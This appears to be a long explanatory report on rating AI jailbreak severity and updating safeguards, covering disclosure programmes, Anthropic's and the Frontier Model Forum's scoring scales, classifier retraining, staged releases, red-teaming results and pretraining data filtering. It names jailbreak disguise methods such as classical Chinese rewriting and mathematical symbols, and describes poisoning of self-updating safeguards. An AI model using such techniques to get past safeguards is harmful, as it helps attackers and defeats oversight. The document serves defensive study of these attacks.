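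Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and tell other developers about it. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks to outside pressure after the US government's intervention in June 2026. A better reason may also be that defenders can use much cyber information, whereas hardly anyone needs details of a nerve agent for protection.

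When a report arrives, the developer tries to reproduce the result. An engineer can often confirm a software flaw by running the supplied example once, but a jailbreak report needs to give the number of tries and successes. Suppose the reporter obtained the forbidden answer in 8 of 10 tries and the developer obtains it in 2 of 10. If the true success rate were 80% and the tries were independent, the developer would get two or fewer successes only about once in 13,000 times. So the two almost certainly tested under different conditions. Perhaps the developer had updated a classifier in the meantime, or the reporter's account had different settings. The developer should find the difference before closing the report, because the jailbreak may still work for some customers.

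The developer next tests how far the jailbreak extends by trying it on other requests, in other subjects and on its other models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers "depth", meaning whether the method works for a single exchange, a long conversation, or a long task in which the model acts on its own. A shallow jailbreak may soon become a deeper one. The paper reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, and days to extend it to tasks with many steps. A report that shows only one forbidden answer can understate the problem.

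### Comparing the output with existing tools

A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard completely and still give an attacker nothing new. Developers therefore compare the jailbreak's output with what attackers can already obtain, and call the difference its capability gain. Anthropic's comparison counts publicly available resources, including vulnerability scanners, attack frameworks and fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails), as things attackers already have.

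The comparison has to include the work the attacker still has to do. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in a program, only two of them real, and an expert needs an hour to check each one. The attacker then spends 25 hours of skilled work for every real flaw. If the same expert can find one in 20 hours with a free scanner, the jailbreak has slowed the attacker down. Anthropic therefore gives a lower score to techniques that produce many false results.

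Anthropic made this kind of comparison after researchers at Amazon reported their jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could find and exploit the same flaws. If so, the jailbreak defeated the safeguard but gave attackers very little. However, the evidence came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from that conclusion, and the test covered only the reported demonstrations, not everything the method might have obtained.

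The result also depends on when the comparison takes place. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw that month. If a jailbroken model had identified it then, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model identifies the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

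### The two scales

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Kumari reports that the forum will test it on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

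Both scales rate jailbreaks on four similar factors. The forum scores each factor from 0 to 3, while Anthropic's scale scores capability gain up to 4.

| Component | Anthropic: low score | Anthropic: high score | Forum: 0 | Forum: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | No better than existing models or tools | Attacks similar to those of a model without safeguards |
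| Breadth, or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated categories without redesign |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or within two tries | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
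| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or almost as easy to find as if it were | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

On Anthropic's scale, capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output helps someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the user must know about language models. A jailbreak that helps a hacking expert a lot but takes great skill with prompts would therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

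Under Anthropic's rules, a rater assigns CJS-0 to any jailbreak with zero capability gain. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and looks up the total in a table of levels. The rater may not lower the resulting level, but may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak could combine with other unfixed ones to do much more harm. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks is CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

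The forum groups capability gain and scope as severity, and the two measures of ease as likelihood. It adds the two subtotals to get a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the result, so an easy and well-known jailbreak cannot get a high rating if it adds nothing to what attackers already have. The forum says developers should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings, and warns that it may still be harmful.

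### Scoring an invented jailbreak

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to write working attacks on one class of flaw in web software. The attacks are better than any public tool can produce and save experts a lot of time, but they fall short of what the model could do without safeguards. The jailbreak takes several rounds of skilled prompting. A researcher found it after a few days with an ordinary account and told only the developer.

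| Component | Anthropic | Forum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 2 | Helps experts, but stays below the top of both scales |
| Breadth, or scope | 1 | 1 | Covers a class of flaws, all within one kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | 1 | 1 | Needs several rounds of skilled prompting |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 | 2 | Secret, but took only a few days to find |
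| Total | 5 | 6 | |

The forum's total is 6 out of 12, with 3 for severity (2 + 1) and 3 for likelihood (1 + 2). The two totals cannot be compared directly because each framework uses its own bands to convert totals into ratings. The individual scores are also judgements, and another rater might reasonably differ by a point on any of them.

The two approaches differ most in the last component. Anthropic gives no points to a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, whereas the forum scores it by the effort, access and equipment needed to find it. The forum's approach seems safer, because a criminal could spend the same few days and find the same method even if the researcher tells no one.

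Suppose someone then posts a ready-made version online that a novice can run. On the forum's scale, ease of deployment and ease of discovery rise to 3, and the total becomes 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 9. On Anthropic's scale, the same two components rise to their maximum. Ratings therefore need a date, and developers have to revise them when a method becomes public.

Suppose that six months later a free model writes the same attacks for anyone who asks. The capability gain falls to zero, and Anthropic's rating falls to CJS-0. The forum's four scores would still add up to 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which is more than the original 6, even though the jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything. The ceiling is meant to correct this.

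Adding scores can also hide important differences. On Anthropic's scale, a secret, difficult jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, the same total as a mildly useful one that scores 1 on all four criteria. The rule that lets raters raise a level deals with this if they use it. Adding can still make sense if each point represents a multiple, as on a logarithmic scale, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the factors behind them. Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic in spirit, but no data yet show that a point of breadth is worth as much as a point of capability gain.

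### The dispute over capability gain

The best argument for rating jailbreaks by capability gain is that it directs effort to where a fix would prevent harm. If a jailbreak yields only tutorial material, blocking it does not stop an attacker, who can still read the tutorial, and a stricter classifier would refuse more legitimate requests. A user who gets past the safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers may likewise get only help that Anthropic would have preferred to give.

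The main objection is that the weakest safeguards in the industry can determine everyone's ratings. FAR.AI, which ranked four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the most advanced AI is only as safe as its least protected model. As models that are cheap to jailbreak become more capable, a jailbreak of a well-protected model gives attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere. Its rating would fall even if the developer had fixed nothing and people were using the jailbreak to commit crimes. The developer would also have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

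The reasoning can become circular. Suppose two equally capable models share a jailbreak. Each developer could rate its own model's jailbreak zero because attackers can get the same help from the other model. Both ratings would follow the rule, but attackers would have a capability that neither company meant to release. Anthropic's description, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. Neither that wording nor the forum's example of other models with fewer safeguards clearly excludes a competitor's model that someone has jailbroken.

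To prevent the worst of this, raters could include in the baseline only what tools and models provide without a jailbreak. They could score a jailbreak that works on several models once, against a baseline that treats all of those models as secure. They could also record the names and versions of the baseline tools and the test date, so that others can repeat the comparison. When a rating falls because other tools have improved, raters should note the reason in a public record, or readers may assume that the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

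None of this removes the basic difficulty, which is that the baseline changes. If a freely downloadable model can perform an attack without a jailbreak, blocking the same ability in another model protects very little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had already acknowledged that thresholds for serious cyber risk are difficult to set. All the forum's members have published frameworks in which such thresholds trigger additional safeguards. A jailbreak may correctly receive a low rating because the dangerous ability is already freely available, so governments need to track the baseline as well as the gain above it.

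Another weakness is the emphasis on experts. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps people who already know how to attack computers, and not only novices. But a method that does little for experts could cause more damage in total if it lets many thousands of novices carry out competent attacks. Although the forum gives its highest score for ease of deployment to methods that a novice can run, its ceiling limits how much that score can add when the capability gain is low. Whether this matters depends on how raters measure gain. If they compare each user's results with what that user could do before, the novices' improvement will count.

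Other scales avoid the moving baseline by leaving it out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on the share of vendors affected, the share of models affected, the share of subjects in which the method works, and the fidelity of the answers:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works in 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. This score does not fall when a competitor's model improves, and other testers can check most of the inputs. But the formula does not account for what attackers already have, so material from a public textbook can score as high as a dangerous discovery. The score measures how thoroughly a method defeats safeguards, which is useful to the engineers who repair them but of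 little use to a government assessing the danger.

CNAS proposes four measures that fall between these approaches: universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the obtained material is and whether attackers could have obtained it otherwise. Diffusion covers how many people can get or reproduce the method. Unlike the two industry scales, the CNAS proposal rates depth separately, which will matter more as models do more work without supervision. CNAS has not published points or thresholds for these measures, so two officials could rate the same jailbreak differently.

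### Who should do the rating

Under either industry scale, a developer can rate its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to choose low ratings because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Each developer also uses its own, mostly unpublished criteria, so a jailbreak that one considers extremely serious may hardly concern another. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level gives some protection, but it applies only after someone at the company has chosen the four scores. Changing the capability gain score from 1 to 0 lowers any jailbreak's rating to informational.

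Interested parties can also disagree in good faith when they lack a common scale, as they did over Fable 5. Anthropic described the potential jailbreak as narrow and supported only by verbal evidence, while the US administration relied on a report from a partner it considered highly credible. Even without settling the dispute, a shared scale would have shown whether they disagreed about what the method could do, how widely it worked or how easily others could find it.

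Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. A researcher who disputed a rating could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. These measures are cheap and could start immediately. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to rate all reports.

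CNAS would have two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on models from different companies and rate them. Both agencies could handle classified information about what attackers can already do, which would improve the baseline for rating attacks. But a government rating could carry political weight, and foreign developers and researchers might hesitate to send powerful attack methods to an intelligence agency.

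Resilient Cyber favours moving the scale to an existing security organisation such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Apostol Vassilev of NIST, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. That may be a reasonable compromise, because developers would probably be less willing to use a scale they had no part in writing.

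### Lessons from software severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary, but they also used its scores for decisions the scores could not support. A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw could be in general, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether a particular company's affected computer is connected to the internet. US federal agencies nevertheless based their repair deadlines mainly on these scores for years.

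Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The newsletter reports that companies can use EPSS to get the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers exploitation and exposure. In general, a severity score should be one of several inputs in deciding what to fix first.

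A developer can check its own logs to see whether a jailbreak is being used. A medium-rated method that appears in 400 accounts probably deserves attention before a high-rated one that only a researcher has used. Discoverability and ease of discovery don't measure actual use, because both estimate how easily attackers could obtain a method, not how many have.

The deploying company has to add its own circumstances to the developer's rating. According to Kumari, Microsoft believes an incident's severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not on the technique alone. If a customer talks the insurer's assistant into approving a false $200 claim, attackers elsewhere gain no new ability to break into computers, so Anthropic's scale might give the method a zero or not cover it at all. But 1,000 such payments would cost the insurer $200,000. The insurer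 should therefore keep its own ranking by possible loss and use the developer's rating only for risk that extends beyond its business. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations will not do this extra work, because most did not do it for software flaws.

Both industry scales are also limited to cyberattacks, although many of the most serious concerns about jailbreaks involve weapons. Starting with cyber makes some sense, because raters can run a jailbroken model and an ordinary scanner on the same software and compare the results within a day. Measuring how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon is slower and more dangerous, and raters would disagree more about the result. Developers might also have to weight the factors in a rating differently, because one successful project could kill a great many people. A secret and difficult method might then deserve a high rating even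 if few people could use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks and to publish criteria for biology that draw on existing standards such as BioTIER.

### Deadlines, other developers and publication

The rating and any evidence that the jailbreak is in use should together determine how soon the developer acts. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not promise to act on any particular finding. A better agreement would set one date by which the developer must reduce the immediate danger, for instance by blocking the reported version or restricting a tool, and a later date from which the researcher may publish.

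Software researchers can enforce such a deadline by publishing whether or not the company has finished its fix, and users can then install a patch or disconnect the affected program. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak is harder to justify, because it helps attackers immediately and users of the model have nothing to install. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme by saying that fixing such problems requires long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, since a developer may stop a reported method within days but need years to correct the underlying weakness. If the deadline arrives without a complete fix, the researcher can still publish the problem's existence, severity and age while withholding the method.

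Other developers need to hear about a jailbreak early, because a method that works on one company's model may well work on another's. The non-disclosure agreements of the weapons bounties do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model, so few developers may learn of the methods that threaten the most models. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its member companies exchange such information. Outsiders do not know how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures.

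An independent clearing house could notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies on the same day. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and will work only if developers respond to the reports.

Notifying more organisations also increases the risk of a leak. If ten organisations receive the full method and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A clearing house could reduce this risk by first sending a general description and the names of the affected models, and releasing the working prompt only to the engineers who need it for a fix. Developers of downloadable models cannot update copies that people already have, but they can still use the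 report to protect their next version.

Keeping a jailbreak secret is reasonable until it is fixed, but the weapons bounties require secrecy indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings, and Anthropic's still applies after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public and drive away capable testers. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Some caution is still sensible for methods that attackers could easily adapt, since even a general description can save them time.

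A public notice about the invented jailbreak could name the affected models and give the four component scores, the baseline used for capability gain, and the dates of the report and the fix. It would leave out the prompt and the attacks the model wrote. With enough such notices, outsiders could calculate how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks of a given severity and see whether that time is getting shorter.

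## How to update safeguards after a jailbreak

How long a fix takes depends mainly on which part of the system the developer changes. The developer can block a text pattern, reword the system prompt, retrain a classifier, retrain the model or remove a feature. Developers seldom publish how long these changes take, so all the times below except the one for classifiers are rough estimates.

| Change | Time to release | What it stops | Side effects |
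|---|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern | Minutes to hours | The reported prompt and close copies | Blocks harmless prompts that contain the pattern |
| Reword the system prompt | Hours | Attacks that a warning helps the model recognise | Can alter unrelated answers |
| Retrain a classifier | Hours to days | Many variations on the reported method | More over-refusals on the same subject |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Similar attacks in every product that uses the model | Can change refusals and abilities elsewhere, so every test needs rerunning |
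| Remove a feature | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the feature | Legitimate users lose it too |

A developer can combine these fixes. It might block the reported prompt within an hour, release a retrained classifier two days later and then lift the block. While it waits for the developer, the insurer in the earlier example can block a pattern, reword its system prompt or stop its assistant from approving payments. Anthropic bases its choice on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good and general the answers it produces are, what each fix would cost, and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users.

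### How much one example can teach a safeguard

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these changes. The researchers attacked three models, all now old, with six jailbreak methods. They gave each defence a few successful prompts from each method, let it adapt, and attacked again. Some new attacks used the same methods to make different harmful requests, while others altered the methods, for example by adding another disguise.

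The best defence was an input classifier retrained on one example of each of the six attack methods. It cut the success rate of attacks that used the same methods by 99.6%, and the success rate of altered versions of those attacks by 93.6%. The altered attacks still used versions of the six methods, so the experiment did not measure how well the classifier would block a new method.

Pattern blocking also worked well at first. Given just one example of each attack method, a language model wrote patterns that cut the success of same-method attacks more than fifteenfold. But when the attacks changed, this defence lost much more of its effect than the retrained classifier did. Another defence added a protective instruction to each user's prompt, which is similar to rewording a system prompt. It handled some altered attacks surprisingly well but was weaker overall than retraining.

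Much of the retrained classifier's success came from training on artificial variations of the example jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues had a language model summarise how each jailbreak worked and apply the same approach to other harmful requests. Without these variations, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. When the model made 1,000 attempts to write variations for each jailbreak method, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variations helped much less.

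All the defences refused somewhat more ordinary conversations after adapting, and the retrained classifier showed the smallest increase. However, the test favoured the classifier because its training data included harmless conversations from the collection used to measure refusals. The experiment also assumed that the developer would discover successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is necessary for a quick response.

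### Retraining a classifier, step by step

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has updated a commercial classifier since April 2026. Two of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the results are self-reported. The first five steps below follow the process in the paper, and the last two are good practice for any update.

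1. **Collect examples.** Sangfor's staff look for new methods in customer feedback, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They confirm that the method is a real threat and assemble at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Human confirmation makes it harder for an attacker to poison the process by planting examples that teach the classifier the wrong lesson.

2. **Generate variants.** Language models work out how the method disguises a request and apply the same disguise to other requests in ten categories of harm. Sangfor uses several models because any one of them may refuse to write some of the examples.

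3. **Add harmless near-neighbours.** About half of the roughly 4,000 new examples are harmless. If the jailbreak rewrites requests in classical Chinese, they include everyday questions in classical Chinese, so that the classifier does not simply learn to block the style. If the problem is a subject, such as help with gambling, they include questions about discouraging gambling.

4. **Train.** The system runs the current classifier on the new examples, keeps all those it gets wrong or is unsure about, and discards many of the easy ones. It then trains a new classifier from the original base model on the remaining examples and those from all earlier updates. Continuing from the current classifier would be quicker, but any damage from a bad update could then carry over into later ones.

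5. **Test on held-out attacks and ordinary traffic.** Sangfor uses a score from 0 to 100 that falls both when the classifier misses an attack and when it blocks something harmless. An update needs at least 95 on the new threat and may not lose more than 5 points on any earlier one. After two failures, a person takes over.

6. **Release to a small share of users.** The old version stays available and continues to serve everyone else.

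7. **Watch, then extend or roll back.** The developer decides in advance what increase in refusals would make it withdraw the update.

One full round takes Sangfor 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that generate the examples are weak in such languages.

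Near-neighbours can also make an update better for legitimate users. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, evidently because it treated role-play itself as a warning sign. After the role-play update, it caught almost 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

Sangfor's rule against losing more than 5 points compares each update only with the version just before it, so six updates in a row could each lose 4 points on the same old attack and still pass. This did not happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues report, where the score for the first threat stayed at around 96. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing each update with the best earlier score.

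Training can be much faster than at Sangfor. In the Anthropic test described earlier, retraining on older attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could still take days. A developer that wants to shorten the time criminals can exploit a jailbreak may therefore gain more from a faster release process than from faster training.

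### Releasing an update in stages

Before relying on an update, the developer can run it in shadow mode, in which the new classifier scores live traffic but its scores have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month from 1 December 2025. Shadow mode shows how many requests the classifier would block, but not how many users would reword a blocked question and succeed, or how many would give up.

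The developer can answer that question by releasing the update to a small share of users. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 100,000, through the new classifier. If the old version blocked 0.05% of legitimate requests, it would have blocked about 50 of these. If the new one blocks a further 0.1%, the count would rise to about 150. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 15, so the developer would notice the increase within a day.

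A small release is mainly a test of an update's side effects, because the benefit is harder to see. If 100 attacks a day used to succeed across the whole service, only about one a day would fall within a 1% release, and a 90% reduction would take several days to show up even if the developer detected every successful attack. Evidence that the update stops the jailbreak therefore has to come from the tests before release.

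Staged release also leaves the other 99% of traffic exposed, and an attacker with several accounts can look for one that still uses the old version. For a serious and widely known jailbreak, releasing the update to everyone at once makes more sense, accepting some over-refusals and reducing them later. Anthropic took a similar approach when it restored Fable 5 with a classifier that also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests.

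### The cost in legitimate requests

Suppose the update in this example goes to everyone. It cuts successful attacks by 90%, from 100 a day to 10, but blocks another 0.1% of the 10 million daily legitimate requests. The service blocks 10,000 more legitimate requests a day to prevent 90 attacks, or about 111 for each attack prevented.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks would have done. If each blocked request costs a user 50 cents in lost time, the update costs $5,000 a day, so it is justified only if the average attack it stops would have caused more than about $56 of harm. Attacks that yield working ransomware would easily exceed that threshold, but attacks that yield only tutorial material might not.

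The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If biologists send 100,000 of the daily requests and all the additional blocks fall on them, the service refuses one in ten of their requests. The developer could exempt vetted biologists or look in their work for harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones and add them to the training data.

Small increases in refusals can also add up. Twenty such updates could block 2% of legitimate requests, or 200,000 a day. A developer can prevent this by setting a limit on total refusals. For an early Anthropic classifier, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals within fixed limits on three sets of prompts. If an update cannot distinguish a new attack from harmless requests, staying within such a limit means letting other attacks through, and the developer has to decide which protection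 matters more.

### When retraining is not enough

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules, which it calls a constitution. It can cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new examples. But retraining could not fully solve the problem described earlier, that the input and output classifiers each check only one side of the conversation. Anthropic had to change the design, and the paper describing the new system came out a year after the paper describing the first.

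The table compares the classifiers in the two papers. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of input and output classifiers, and report how much compute their other systems use relative to that pair.

| System | Human red-teaming | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 4,720 hours; no universal jailbreak | About 44% | High; classifiers as large as the protected model |
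| Improved version, 2025 | None aimed at this version | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% of the model's running cost |
| Older pair, rebuilt | 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | The baseline for the rows below |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% | 27.8% of the baseline |
| Final system, 2026 | 1 in 198,000 attempts, over 1,736 hours | 0.05% | 3.5% of the baseline |

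Human red-teamers attacked only one of the two 2025 systems, a prototype that was too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version only with automated attacks, so neither system was shown to be both usable and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack.

The biggest improvement by 2026 was in how much computing the safeguards added. The two-stage design, newer models and a more efficient way of running them cut this to 27.8% of what the older pair added. The probe, which passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that needs more computing, then cut it by a further factor of eight, to 3.5% of the older pair's. If the older pair added roughly 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as the improved 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%.

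The new design explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because the older pair, once rebuilt, already refused only 0.073%. The original figure was also imprecise, since its 0.38 points amount to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

It is also uncertain how much harder the final system is to break. It has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per query, but that rate rests on a single discovery. If attempts were independent, red-teamers would still have found at most one weakness about 48% of the time if the final system were as weak as the two-stage system, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the older pair. The results do show fairly well that Anthropic greatly reduced the cost without an obvious loss of strength.

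### Safeguards that learn while in use

Several research groups are trying to shorten the update cycle by building safeguards that learn from attacks as they arrive. According to *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), most safeguards retain nothing from the attacks they block or miss, while attackers learn from every refusal. In its experiments, one safeguard stopped nearly all attacks of a fixed kind but failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker could adapt.

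*GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a system that examines prompts and answers and revises its own detection methods. When it started without any preparation, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 adversarial prompts. That is quick compared with human teams, but the attacks it misses while learning can do harm. If detection improved evenly over those 90 prompts, about 52 of them would have got through. At the 80% detection rate, one in five would still get through afterwards.

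A developer can do some of this learning before release. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier in repeated rounds against an automated attacker, which adds new strategies each time the classifier improves. No customer is at risk during training, but the classifier is trained only against attacks this attacker can generate.

A safeguard also learns only from the attacks it detects. Ming and colleagues compared Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier method that retrains when it detects unusual prompts. AdaptiveGuard learned to block jailbreaks with strange wording, but it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text. It scored 19 out of 100 on one of them, while Sangfor's classifier scored 99. Sangfor often learns about such gaps from customers.

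Faster learning also makes poisoning more dangerous. If a safeguard updates itself every hour without review, attackers could send it many harmless questions disguised as attacks, until it blocks those questions for everyone. Sangfor keeps its human check for this reason. The check takes two hours of a 16-hour round, so removing it would save little time.

### Whether updating is an endless chase

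Critics can fairly say that all this treats symptoms. The developer blocks one way of extracting dangerous knowledge, but the model still has the knowledge and attackers look for another way. Peng and colleagues themselves note that attackers publicly broke many earlier defences within hours of their release.

An update may protect against more than the reported jailbreak. Anthropic expects its safeguards to become stronger as it fixes jailbreaks, because training against some kinds has protected against others. It cites the improved 2025 classifiers, which stopped about 95% of attempts that used methods absent from their training.

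Sangfor's results are less encouraging. Its update against classical Chinese rewriting also helped against an independently published version of that attack, raising the score from 75 to 94. But it had almost no effect on attacks disguised with mathematical symbols. The score for those rose only from 58 to 69 over five updates against other threats, then reached 97 after the sixth update, which trained on them directly.

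Differences in training may explain the gap. Anthropic trained large classifiers on many kinds of disguise at once, whereas Sangfor updated a small one for a single threat at a time. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally improved with size, more training data and a wider range of disguises. Developers who want their updates to generalise should therefore probably train on a broad collection of attacks each time, even when only one is new.

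Another argument for quick updates is that they shorten a jailbreak's useful life. In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 the company knew of no public ones, which was better than it had predicted, although it could not rule out private ones.

Updating a classifier helps only where the classifier is running. The same report says that Anthropic would consider a failure of its output classifiers somewhat worse than a period with a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare. By that standard, the eleven-month gap in classifier coverage on its contractor platforms was worse than Anthropic had predicted, at least among the people with access to those platforms.

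Fixing a jailbreak sooner helps only if the attacker needs it for a long time, and even an attacker who needs many answers may not. Suppose someone needs 30 answers and a jailbreak works one day in ten. If each question depends on the result of an experiment, the fixes will repeatedly interrupt the project, but if the attacker can ask all 30 questions in an afternoon, one day of access is enough. Anthropic assumes the first case in its weapons safeguards, but acknowledges that a novice might obtain a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model.

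Critics object that developers must close every gap because an attacker needs only one. They are right when a single answer could cause a disaster, and Peng and colleagues agree that rapid response alone may be inadequate in those cases. For most other misuse, closing every gap matters less than making each new one take longer to find than the last.

The evidence on this from Anthropic's systems is mixed. Red-teamers reported that universal jailbreaks of the two older systems took an average of 27 hours to find and that the only serious weakness in the final system took 30, so a successful search took about as long as before. But red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, and most of that time produced nothing serious. An attacker now faces a high chance of failure, which will deter people who want a quick profit more than those who are determined and well funded.

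### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can address the cause more directly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they process an enormous collection of text. If the developer removes dangerous material from that text beforehand, even a jailbreak that bypasses every refusal may yield little useful information.

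In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A simple program searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats. In the more selective version of the filter, a small classifier then examined documents from the last part of training that contained at least two such terms. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had marked, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

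The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with further training, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining.

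This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove a separate classifier and retrain the model. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text these models were first trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the protection would now cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need to know how to train a model and to find suitable text, which may be the harder part.

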